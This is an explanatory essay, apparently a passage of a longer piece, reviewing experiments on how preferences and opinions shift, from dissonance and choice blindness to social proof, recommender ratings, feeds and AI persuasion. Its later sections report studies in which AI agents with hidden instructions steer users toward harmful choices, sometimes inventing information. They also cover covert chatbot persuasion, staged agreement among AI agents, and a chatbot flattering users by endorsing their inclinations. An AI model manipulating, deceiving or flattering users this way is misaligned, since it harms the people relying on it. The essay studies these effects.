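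*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated that experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people. Most were students who wrote arguments for an unpopular policy at their own university, usually higher tuition fees. The experimenters told some that whether to write was entirely up to them, and simply instructed others to write. A third group wrote about something else.

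| What students wrote | Average shift towards the policy, on a nine-point scale |
|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, by choice | 1.00 |
| Arguments for the policy, on instruction | 0.97 |
| Suggestions for other topics | 0.47 |

Writing the arguments changed attitudes by about half a point more than writing about something else, but freedom made no difference. Final attitudes differed by 0.26 standard deviations between the first and last groups.

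Critics objected that even the students under instruction felt moderately free, so both groups may have felt dissonance. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), the replication team's reply, points out that nine earlier studies had reported even higher felt freedom in that condition, and that the researchers had counted those results as support for the theory. The team does not claim to have refuted dissonance theory. But a simpler explanation is that people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for a policy find some of them persuasive. The students who felt most uncomfortable while writing ended up less favourable to the policy than the others, which one would not expect if they were changing their minds to relieve discomfort.

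*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons, and people explained why they had picked the face they had rejected, an effect called choice blindness. Johansson and colleagues (2013) later used such swaps to show that choices affect later preferences. Their method avoids Chen and Risen's objection because the face people defended was the one they had liked less.

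People also often fail to notice when their stated opinions have been changed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick questionnaire to reverse two of each person's moral opinions, and 69 percent missed at least one reversal. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's survey answers to put them in the opposite political camp. People noticed no more than 22 percent of the changes. Afterward, up to 48 percent were open to switching sides, though that figure includes some who were already undecided.

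In Argentina, however, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in how people intended to vote. People were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so they seem to have partly registered that something was wrong.

Most of these experiments end within the hour. The main exception is *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018). In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, the researchers covertly reversed some of the participants' answers about political issues. Some people only confirmed the altered answers, while others also had to give reasons for them. People corrected about half of the alterations. A week later, attitudes were still shifted toward the false answers, considerably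 more so among those who had given reasons.

A week is not long, and the researchers had to deceive people face to face to get the effect. Still, many AI assistants now keep notes about their users. If the travel assistant wrongly recorded that the woman prefers flying, repeated this to her and asked her why, it would closely resemble Strandberg and colleagues' procedure without anyone intending it. No one appears to have tested whether such an error would lead users to adopt the recorded preference.

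### When someone else takes it away

Experiments that remove an option are closer to the fable of the fox and the grapes than experiments in which people choose to give something up or write an essay against it. In some of these removal experiments, people want the missing option more.

In the 1960s, Brehm and his colleagues had students rate four records and promised them a choice of one. When the students heard that their third favourite had not arrived, they tended to rate it higher than before. Brehm called this reaction reactance, an urge to recover a threatened freedom. Elster called such preferences counteradaptive.

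Whether people resist or adapt to a loss may depend on how final it looks. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Those told that the change was certain became more favourable to it, while those told that it might still fail became less favourable. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin found the same kind of shift outside the laboratory. Opinion of a San Francisco ban on plastic water bottles improved once it took effect, apparently before people could have learned much from living with it.

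These results suggest that an assistant that quietly drops an option will not provoke much resistance, because users won't notice a threat to their choices. But for the same reason, they will have nothing to rationalize. The woman who never hears that night trains are gone has no motive to decide that they were uncomfortable anyway. She will more likely stop thinking about them, and book one if it reappears. A notice that night trains are permanently unavailable might turn her against them more than silence would.

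### Choosing what to prefer

Economists have tried to explain such patterns by treating preferences as something people partly choose. The fullest version is *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), by Douglas Bernheim, Luca Braghieri and colleagues. In their model, people adopt worldviews that determine how they judge their experiences. When they consider adopting a new worldview, they evaluate the future partly by their current one and partly by the new one. Mindset flexibility is the weight they give to the new worldview.

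Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. Suppose the traveller can think like a train lover, as she does now, or like a frequent flyer, and would enjoy each trip as follows.

| Worldview | Night train | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Train lover | 10 | 4 |
| Frequent flyer | 3 | 8 |

Let *f* be her flexibility, between 0 and 1, and let *r* be the chance that trains will be available next time. If she stays a train lover, she takes the train when she can and flies when she can't:

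value of staying = 10*r* + 4(1 − *r*) = 4 + 6*r*

If she becomes a frequent flyer, she will fly in either case. Her present self rates that at 4 and her future self at 8:

value of switching = 4(1 − *f*) + 8*f* = 4 + 4*f*

So switching is better when *f* is greater than 1.5*r*. If trains are always available, *r* is 1 and she never switches. If they are gone for good, *r* is 0 and any flexibility is enough. With a flexibility of 0.6, she switches once she thinks the chance of getting a train is below 40 percent. This fits the finding that people come round to a restriction when it looks certain but not when it might still be dropped, although other theories could also explain that.

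The same calculation shows why a completely inflexible person (*f* = 0) would not adapt even to a fairly hopeless situation. She judges everything by her present tastes, so to her, becoming a frequent flyer only brings the risk of ignoring the train if it comes back.

Bernheim and colleagues describe the change in what people want as a choice, whereas Elster thought it happened without people noticing. If people can only pick a worldview deliberately, their theory describes character planning and does not explain the fox. Mindset flexibility is also hard to observe, and no published study appears to have measured it in people who use feeds or assistants. Even so, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) drew on the theory to simulate such users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

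### Two ways to get five stars

Suppose satisfaction is roughly what people get minus what they hoped for. If the traveller hopes for a trip worth 7 and gets one worth 6, her satisfaction is −1. The assistant can raise it to +1 by finding her a trip worth 8. Her satisfaction will also rise to +1, and she will give the same rating, if she keeps getting trips worth 6 but comes to hope for only 5.

Asking her more often doesn't help, since she is telling the truth each time. Switching from ratings to engagement doesn't help either. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard engagement metrics don't account for changes in preferences, so a system could completely overwrite what a user wants and still appear to perform well if the user stays engaged.

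The company would need information from outside the score to tell the two apart. It could keep offering trains to a random group of users throughout, then restore them for everyone and compare bookings. If the users who had not been offered trains now book fewer of them than the others do, even when trains are clearly shown, the assistant has probably changed something about those users. The change might be in their habits or their knowledge of trains, so the company would still have to ask them why they book fewer. If they say they are perfectly happy to fly, the company would then face the disagreement between Bruckner and Nussbaum, which booking data cannot resolve.

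## How much do other people's choices change what a person likes?

Suppose the travel assistant does bring night trains back, with a note saying that 83 percent of travellers on this route fly. The woman books a flight. Psychologists call it social proof when people treat other people's choices as a reason to choose or like the same thing. It could have affected her in three ways, which we can't tell apart from her booking alone. She may have learned something, for example that the trains are probably unreliable. She may have wanted to fit in with colleagues who all fly, or she may have come to like flying more.

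Two tests would help tell these apart. One is to let her choose where nobody will find out. The other is to tell her that the 83 percent was made up and ask her again.

| What the note did | If she chooses in private | If she learns the figure was made up |
|---|---|---|
| Taught her about quality | She still flies | She reconsiders |
| Made her want to fit in | She reconsiders | She reconsiders |
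| Made her like flying more | She still flies | She still flies |

Asking people in private is a weaker test of sincerity than it looks, because they may conform to an audience they only imagine. *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value* (Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell, 2011) cites a review of nearly 100 experiments in which people agreed with a group as often when they answered anonymously as when they answered in public. This held even in versions of Solomon Asch's experiments, where the rest of the group gave plainly wrong answers.

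### Eight copies of the same market

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to know how much of a hit song's success comes from its already being popular, because each song is released into the world only once. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) addressed this by following the same songs in several separate groups of listeners. The study's website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults. Visitors chose songs to hear, rated each from one to five stars and could then download it.

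About a fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, and they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers used a song's share of downloads among the people who saw no counts as a measure of its quality.

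They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. The second time, visitors in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

Showing people download counts made the songs' success more unequal. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. In both experiments, the coefficient was higher in all eight worlds than among people who saw no counts, and it was higher in the second experiment than in the first.

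Download counts also made success harder to predict. The researchers measured the gap between a song's share of downloads in one world and its share in another, then averaged these gaps over every pair of worlds and every song. The average gap was larger than the one between random halves of the group that saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times* that "Lockdown", by a band called 52metro, ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

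It is less clear that anyone's liking changed. According to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, 6,626 of 21,971 listens (30 percent) in the first experiment's eight worlds led to a download, compared with 29 percent among people who saw no counts. In the second experiment, the figures were 40 and 39 percent. These totals could hide changes for individual songs, but Coco Krumme and colleagues concluded in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012) that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it.

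That result suggests the counts mainly guided people's attention. People may still come to like a popular song more as they hear it more often, but Music Lab visitors took part only once. The stronger effects in the second experiment are also hard to interpret because popular songs were at the top of the page, where people would probably have clicked on them more anyway, and 74 percent of participants were female, compared with 36 percent in the first.

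### Turning the chart upside down

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested the effect of false popularity in an experiment with 12,207 new participants. They let download counts build up and then inverted them in some worlds, so that the most popular song swapped counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on.

The false ranking became partly true for most songs, as those with inflated counts attracted more downloads and those with deflated counts attracted fewer. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order. People in the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs, presumably because they followed the chart to worse ones.

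*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers an explanation for such recoveries. Even if many people follow the crowd, others choose what they think is best, and their choices gradually give later people a reason to make the same choices.

A simple calculation shows why only the best songs might recover. Suppose there are two songs, and a share *a* of listeners would prefer the better one if they judged for themselves. A share *c* of listeners always download whichever song is ahead. If the worse song has a false lead, the better song gets *a*(1 − *c*) of the new downloads. It catches up only if that is more than half, which means that

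*c* < 1 − 1/(2*a*)

| Share who prefer the better song | It recovers if the share of copiers is below |
|---|---|
| 70% | 29% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 55% | 9% |

A slightly better song can stay behind forever even if nine in ten people judge for themselves. When it does catch up, it can do so slowly. If 20 percent of listeners download whichever song is ahead, and 70 percent of the rest prefer the better song, then the better song gets 56 of every 100 new downloads while it is behind. If it started 60 downloads behind, it would catch up after 500 more listeners.

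### One false vote

The inversion changed every count at once, but a much smaller manipulation can also have an effect. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor added a single false vote to some new comments on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they gave 4,049 of 101,281 comments a false up-vote and 1,942 a false down-vote, and used the rest as a comparison.

The next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32 percent more likely to vote it up. According to MIT News, these comments ended with scores 25 percent higher on average. They were also 30 percent more likely to reach a very high score. Readers did not correct the false up-votes by voting those comments down more often.

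False down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes to cancel them out, so final scores hardly changed. Watts suggested that friends of the commenters might be countering the down-votes, and wondered whether the site's users were unusually positive in general. False up-votes led to more up-votes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in discussions of economics, IT or general news.

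The false vote might have raised scores by changing people's opinions or by drawing in more generous voters. The researchers could check whether the mix of voters had changed because they saw the same users vote many times. In Taylor (2013), *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, one of the three researchers reports finding little sign that different kinds of people turned out to vote. The same groups of users gave a larger share of up-votes. Taylor concludes that changed opinions account for at least part of the effect. But an up-vote is a quick signal of approval, and nobody asked the voters later what they thought of the comments.

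The earlier finding that readers correct unfair down-votes has not always replicated. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports two similar experiments that found nearly the opposite for comments.

| First vote | Final score of posts | Final score of comments |
|---|---|---|
| False up-vote | 11% higher | No reliable increase |
| False down-vote | 5% lower | 37% lower |

Visibility may explain some of the difference. On sites that put high-scoring comments first, one early down-vote can hide a comment from the readers who would have corrected its score. If so, a false vote's effect depends on how the site ranks comments as well as on its readers.

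### A number on the screen

Many apps show a prediction such as "you would give this 4.5 stars", based on other people's ratings. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether such predictions affect the ratings people then give (journal version: *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, 2013).

In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some were told that a recommender system predicted they would give it 4.5 stars out of 5, and others that it predicted 1.5, but both predictions were made up.

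| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after "4.5" | Average rating after "1.5" |
|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 3.48 | 2.78 |
| After watching | 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Before watching, from a system "in its early stages" | 3.08 | 2.83 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22. The difference in the first row is 0.71 standard deviations. That difference nearly disappeared when the researchers described the system as unfinished, so people were not just echoing any number they saw. As with the anchors in the pricing experiments, the number had more influence when it seemed informative.

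The second row is the most useful for judging whether liking changed. A prediction shown after the episode affected ratings about as much as one shown before it, even though the later prediction could not have made the episode more enjoyable to watch. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the number influences people while they are working out their rating. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same team, found a smaller bias when the prediction appeared as a graphic instead of a number. This also suggests that some of the effect comes from seeing a number on the same scale as the rating.

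In the other two experiments, researchers secretly raised or lowered a working recommender system's predicted ratings. People rated television programmes about half a star higher when the prediction had been raised by 1.5 stars than when it had been lowered by 1.5. With jokes, each extra star in the prediction raised people's ratings by an average of 0.35 stars.

This pull can mislead a company that uses the ratings to check its predictions. Suppose someone would give a joke 3 stars if left alone, and the system predicts 4. With a pull of 0.35, the person gives it 3.35, so the prediction appears to be off by 0.65 stars instead of 1, even though it is no more accurate. If the system is then trained on that rating, it will overestimate how much the person likes such jokes.

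### Asked again, alone

Unlike these experiments, one by Zaki and colleagues asked people for their opinions again after the information that might sway them was gone. In it, 14 young men rated the attractiveness of 180 women's faces from 1 to 7. After most ratings, the men saw what they believed was the average rating from several hundred peers. In fact, a program had set it to match their own rating or to differ by two or three points.

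Half an hour later, the men rated the faces again in a brain scanner, without seeing the peer ratings. On average, their ratings rose by 0.10 points for faces that peers had supposedly rated higher than they had, and fell by 0.33 for faces that peers had supposedly rated lower. Together, these changes moved the two groups of faces 0.43 points apart. Measured against the men's first ratings, the supposed peer ratings for the two groups were four to six points apart, so the men's ratings shifted by roughly a tenth of that difference or less.

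The researchers used the scans to test whether the men really saw the faces differently. Two brain regions that respond to rewards, including when the men won money, were more active for faces with high peer ratings. Zaki and colleagues take this as evidence of private acceptance, since a wish to please the researchers seems unlikely to change activity there. The result is suggestive, but these regions might also respond to the memory of a high number. The men also still believed the peer ratings were real, so their new opinions could have depended on what they thought they had learned from them.

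In experiments like this, people can also seem to conform when their ratings are only drifting back towards their usual value, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a woman would usually give a face about 4 out of 7, but in a generous moment gives it 6. If the group's rating differs from hers by two points, it has to be lower, because the scale stops at 7. When she later returns to her usual 4, she seems to have conformed.

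Yu and Chen (2015) showed in *The need to control for regression to the mean* that regression to the mean can look like conformity. They told 13 students that a group rating was on the screen but that they couldn't see it. In the usual analysis, the students' ratings of faces appeared to conform to these invisible group ratings. The effect vanished when the researchers compared only faces with similar initial ratings, a precaution that Zaki and colleagues had taken.

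Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, tested whether any conformity remained after accounting for regression toward the mean. They showed group ratings to half of 54 women and hid them from the other half. Ratings seemed to move towards the group's in both halves, but more so among the women who had seen the group's ratings. So the conformity was real, but earlier studies that ignored regression toward the mean had probably overstated it.

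The effect of group opinion seems to fade within days. In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Rongjun Yu had Chinese students rate 280 faces, see supposed averages from 200 other students, and come back later to rate the faces again. *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that ratings were still closer to the group's after one day and three days. The researchers found no effect among students who returned after seven days or three months.

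The shift may have shrunk steadily until it was too small to detect, rather than ending suddenly on the fourth day. The students also saw each group rating only once, for a face that meant nothing to them, mixed in with 279 others, whereas a music app can show its chart at every visit. Still, if the effect of seeing a group's opinion once wears off within a week, an app that relies on social proof would have to keep showing that opinion.

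### When the crowd is artificial

Earlier studies used real crowds or ones invented by researchers, but chatbots make it easy to produce a crowd that talks. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews research on whether people conform to machines, and the results are mixed. One repeat of Asch's experiment with robots found no significant conformity, a later one did, and in another study children went along with the robots while adults tended to resist. In an experiment that measured liking directly, people's liking for a topic changed more when they watched a robot persuade another agent than when the robot tried to persuade them.

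Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 British and American adults each join a group chat with three AI agents. Participants discussed one factual claim and one question of values, such as a policy preference, and repeatedly rated their opinion from −50 to +50. For some, all three agents disagreed with them throughout, and for others, only one did. For the rest, one agent disagreed at first and the other two later agreed with it.

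On factual claims, people who faced three opposing agents changed their opinions fastest and furthest. Depending on the stage of the chat, they moved 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than people whose agents switched sides gradually. On questions of values, people moved about 7 points less on average, and the differences between the versions were smaller and less consistent. So the artificial majority had less effect on values, which are closer to preferences than factual claims are.

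Lee and Lee attribute the effect to the agents' agreement rather than to what they wrote. But three opponents also supply more arguments than one, and more arguments can change a reasonable person's mind. When the agents sounded scripted or repetitive, some participants suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly. Some dismissed the agents who agreed with them as "yes-men".

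In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people predicted facts about strangers, such as whether someone earned over $50,000, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Three advisers helped more than one did, but five were no better than three. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to go along.

It can make sense to trust advisers who agree. Each adviser in this experiment was right 70 percent of the time. If three such advisers make their mistakes independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous answer is right with probability

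0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 93%

If the three agents are copies of one model, they always agree, and their unanimous answer is right only 70 percent of the time. The person sees three matching answers in either case, so Lee and Lee suggest that a chat should show whether its agents share tools, memory or sources.

People also resist advice they think comes from a machine. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), this resistance competed with a tendency to favour whatever was close to the group's norm. The agents had much less influence when they did not start out aligned or keep their message consistent. AI accounts that pass as human would presumably meet less resistance, and their operators can keep their messages consistent.

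In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warn that large numbers of coordinated AI accounts could fake a public consensus. Lee and Lee warn that a company or campaign could stage agreement among agents, which they call "consensus theater", and that agents could cite one another until a false claim looks well supported. Neither paper measured such a campaign's effect on what people want. Experiments have shown that false votes change later votes, and that agents who agree can change people's answers during a single session. But nobody appears to have told people afterwards that the accounts were fake and checked a week later whether they still liked what the crowd had seemed to like.

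## How far have feeds and chatbots shifted people in experiments?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, including Lee and Lee's, where people argued with three AI agents, participants had agreed to discuss a set topic in a chat. Two large studies from 2026 suggest that persuasion depends heavily on this. In one, a short conversation with an AI moved people's political opinions further than champion debaters did. In the other, a chatbot slipped in arguments against its users' views for eight weeks and hardly changed their minds.

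### Fourteen minutes with a persuader

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or human persuader for about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

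The human experts had good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues. The researchers paid them to prepare, and the best could win £1,000.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
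| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were poor at telling them apart.

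So these conversations probably worked largely by changing what people believed. Someone who supports a policy after reading 37 claims about it may want the same things as before but now think the policy will deliver them.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people chose to give to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that we may not learn much about ordinary donations from decisions about fractions of a pound.

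### Eight weeks of hints

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and the other usual features, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly divided the voters into three groups.

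For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instruction limited it to raising the subject in passing, where it fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. The second and third groups had an ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey each person in the third group also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

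The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. This effect is barely distinguishable from zero, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move the same person to the 64th percentile. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments moved support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

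The two studies agree more closely than their headlines suggest. The open conversation moved people 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 12 percent of the scale's length. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments moved people about 13 percent of the length of theirs. In both studies, AI is persuasive once people are discussing the question, but the studies differ on what happens when nobody has asked for that discussion.

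### Where the other nine-tenths went

Low exposure explains part of the gap. Basic income came up in only about 3.4 percent of the first group's conversations. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in that group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all users a daily economics story and suggested questions about money, but 40 percent of the group still never saw basic income mentioned.

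It is possible to correct for this. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, then

effect on those it reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That doubles the effect but still leaves it at only a fifth of the open conversation's.

Attention probably explains much of the rest. In a typical conversation with a hidden argument, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, in the middle of a discussion about something else. In the open conversation, they totaled 212 words, and basic income was the only subject. People whose earlier chats had suggested many openings for arguments got more than twice as many arguments as people with few openings, but their views shifted no further.

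The researchers also measured the two effects at different times, surveying people right after the open conversation but possibly weeks after a hidden argument. The estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the survey, and 0.09 among those who had one in the previous week. This would fit an effect that fades quickly, though people who happened to discuss money that week may differ from those who didn't.

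Both chatbots argued about the same topic, so the topic cannot explain the gap, though it does affect how far the result generalises. Velez and colleagues picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because everyday talk about jobs and money gives a chatbot openings to raise it. Only 0.04 percent of conversations on the platform concerned abortion, so a chatbot with a hidden agenda on that subject would have had far fewer chances to pursue it. The models were not too weak to persuade people, since in a separate test the same two shifted views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in one open conversation.

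The role of consent is less clear. The open chatbot persuaded people even though they could easily tell it was trying to, so noticing the attempt isn't enough to defeat it. Agreeing to the conversation may matter mostly because people then read what the chatbot writes. They may also argue back less than they would with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone chatted with an AI but some people thought it was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine.

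Even the hints could hurt a company that used them, because people who received them rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. They did not send detectably fewer messages, so a system that only counted messages would have missed this effect. But the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, which may have hidden a real decline in messages.

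### Advice from a chatbot with no agenda

Most chatbots are not instructed to persuade anyone. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested how ordinary advice affects a choice with real money at stake. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

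| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

These differences are not statistically significant. But the experiment could have missed a modest effect, since the data are compatible with ChatGPT having lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by as much as £1.

People rated the AI's advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than the human advice. The most likely reason it changed so little is that it hardly disagreed with them. ChatGPT endorsed what the person was inclined to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so it seems to have adjusted to the user in conversation.

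When an AI does recommend something different, people often move towards it. In Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension among eleven products and then saw either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37 percent of the gap between the recommendations. If one recommendation had put 80 percent in shares and the other 30 percent, the groups' final shareholdings would have differed by roughly 18 percentage points.

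Adding a short rationale to the recommendation made no detectable difference, which suggests that people were deferring to it more than weighing its reasons. That is reasonable for someone who knows little about pensions. They probably still wanted the same thing from retirement, but a company that chose the recommendation would have changed where their money went.

### Hidden aims and borrowed words

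In two other sets of experiments, the system hid its aim and people still shifted a great deal, which suggests that covert influence can work even though the hints failed.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about purchases or personal conflicts. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for a quarrel. People rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. Some agents tried to help, while others had a secret instruction to promote a harmful option. Some of the agents with the secret instruction also had a list of psychological tactics.

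In the financial dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 61 percent of cases with the manipulative agent and 28 percent with the helpful one. (The abstract gives 62 and 36 percent.) In the emotional dilemmas, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. The list of tactics made little difference to these rates. Most people described the manipulative agents as helpful.

People's rankings of the options shifted a lot, so their preferences changed in the basic sense. But some of the harmful products they chose did not exist, and the agents that had tactics sometimes made up information. A person who picks a fictitious product because an assistant praised it has mainly acquired a false belief. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by following bad advice.

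The other experiments concern software that finishes people's sentences. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, a *Science Advances* paper by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first of its two experiments, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in schools. Some had a writing assistant that kept suggesting phrases in favour of the tests, and they could accept a suggestion by pressing a key.

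Afterwards, these people favoured the tests more than those who wrote unaided, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift was larger than among people who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, so the arguments alone do not explain it. The roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. For the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' views weeks in advance. The 1,097 participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and their views again moved towards the assistant's.

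Williams-Ceci and colleagues cannot say why this happens. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or just have one side's arguments fresh in mind. The third explanation fits the large replication of the induced-compliance experiments, in which writing arguments shifted students' attitudes whether or not the students felt free to refuse.

The covert writing assistant shifted opinions by about as much as an open argument did in the basic income study. Unlike the hints, both the assistant and the argument reached people who were already thinking hard about the question. The manipulative shopping agents had the same advantage.

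Warnings have had mixed results against this kind of influence. Telling people that the writing assistant was biased, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested more specific warnings with 488 people who sought advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. The interface labelled manipulative tactics in the agent's messages as they arrived and explained what the agent might gain. People who saw the labels shifted their beliefs 78 percent less. A specific warning at the moment of influence may work better than a general one, but labels that call an adviser manipulative would also make people reluctant to admit that they agreed with it.

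### Rearranging the feed

The largest experiments on feeds found little change in political attitudes. One might have expected feeds to have larger effects than chatbots' hints, because a feed determines which subjects come up, while a chatbot can only drop a hint when a relevant subject arises.

Before the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to alter the feeds of consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for about three months. The study covered more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different posts, but their views on policy and their feelings about the two parties did not detectably change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook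 are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote. The effects on polarisation and on opinions of the candidates were close to zero.

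These results are good evidence that a few months with a different feed, or none, does not transform people's politics, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of use. Most participants had long been on the platforms, and the experiments did not undo anything they had already learned from the usual feed or remove the accounts it had led them to follow. Meta also changed its ranking during the election period to reduce misinformation, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one.

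In a later experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was switched off. If the same thing happened on Facebook, switching off the ranking there would have revealed little about its earlier effects.

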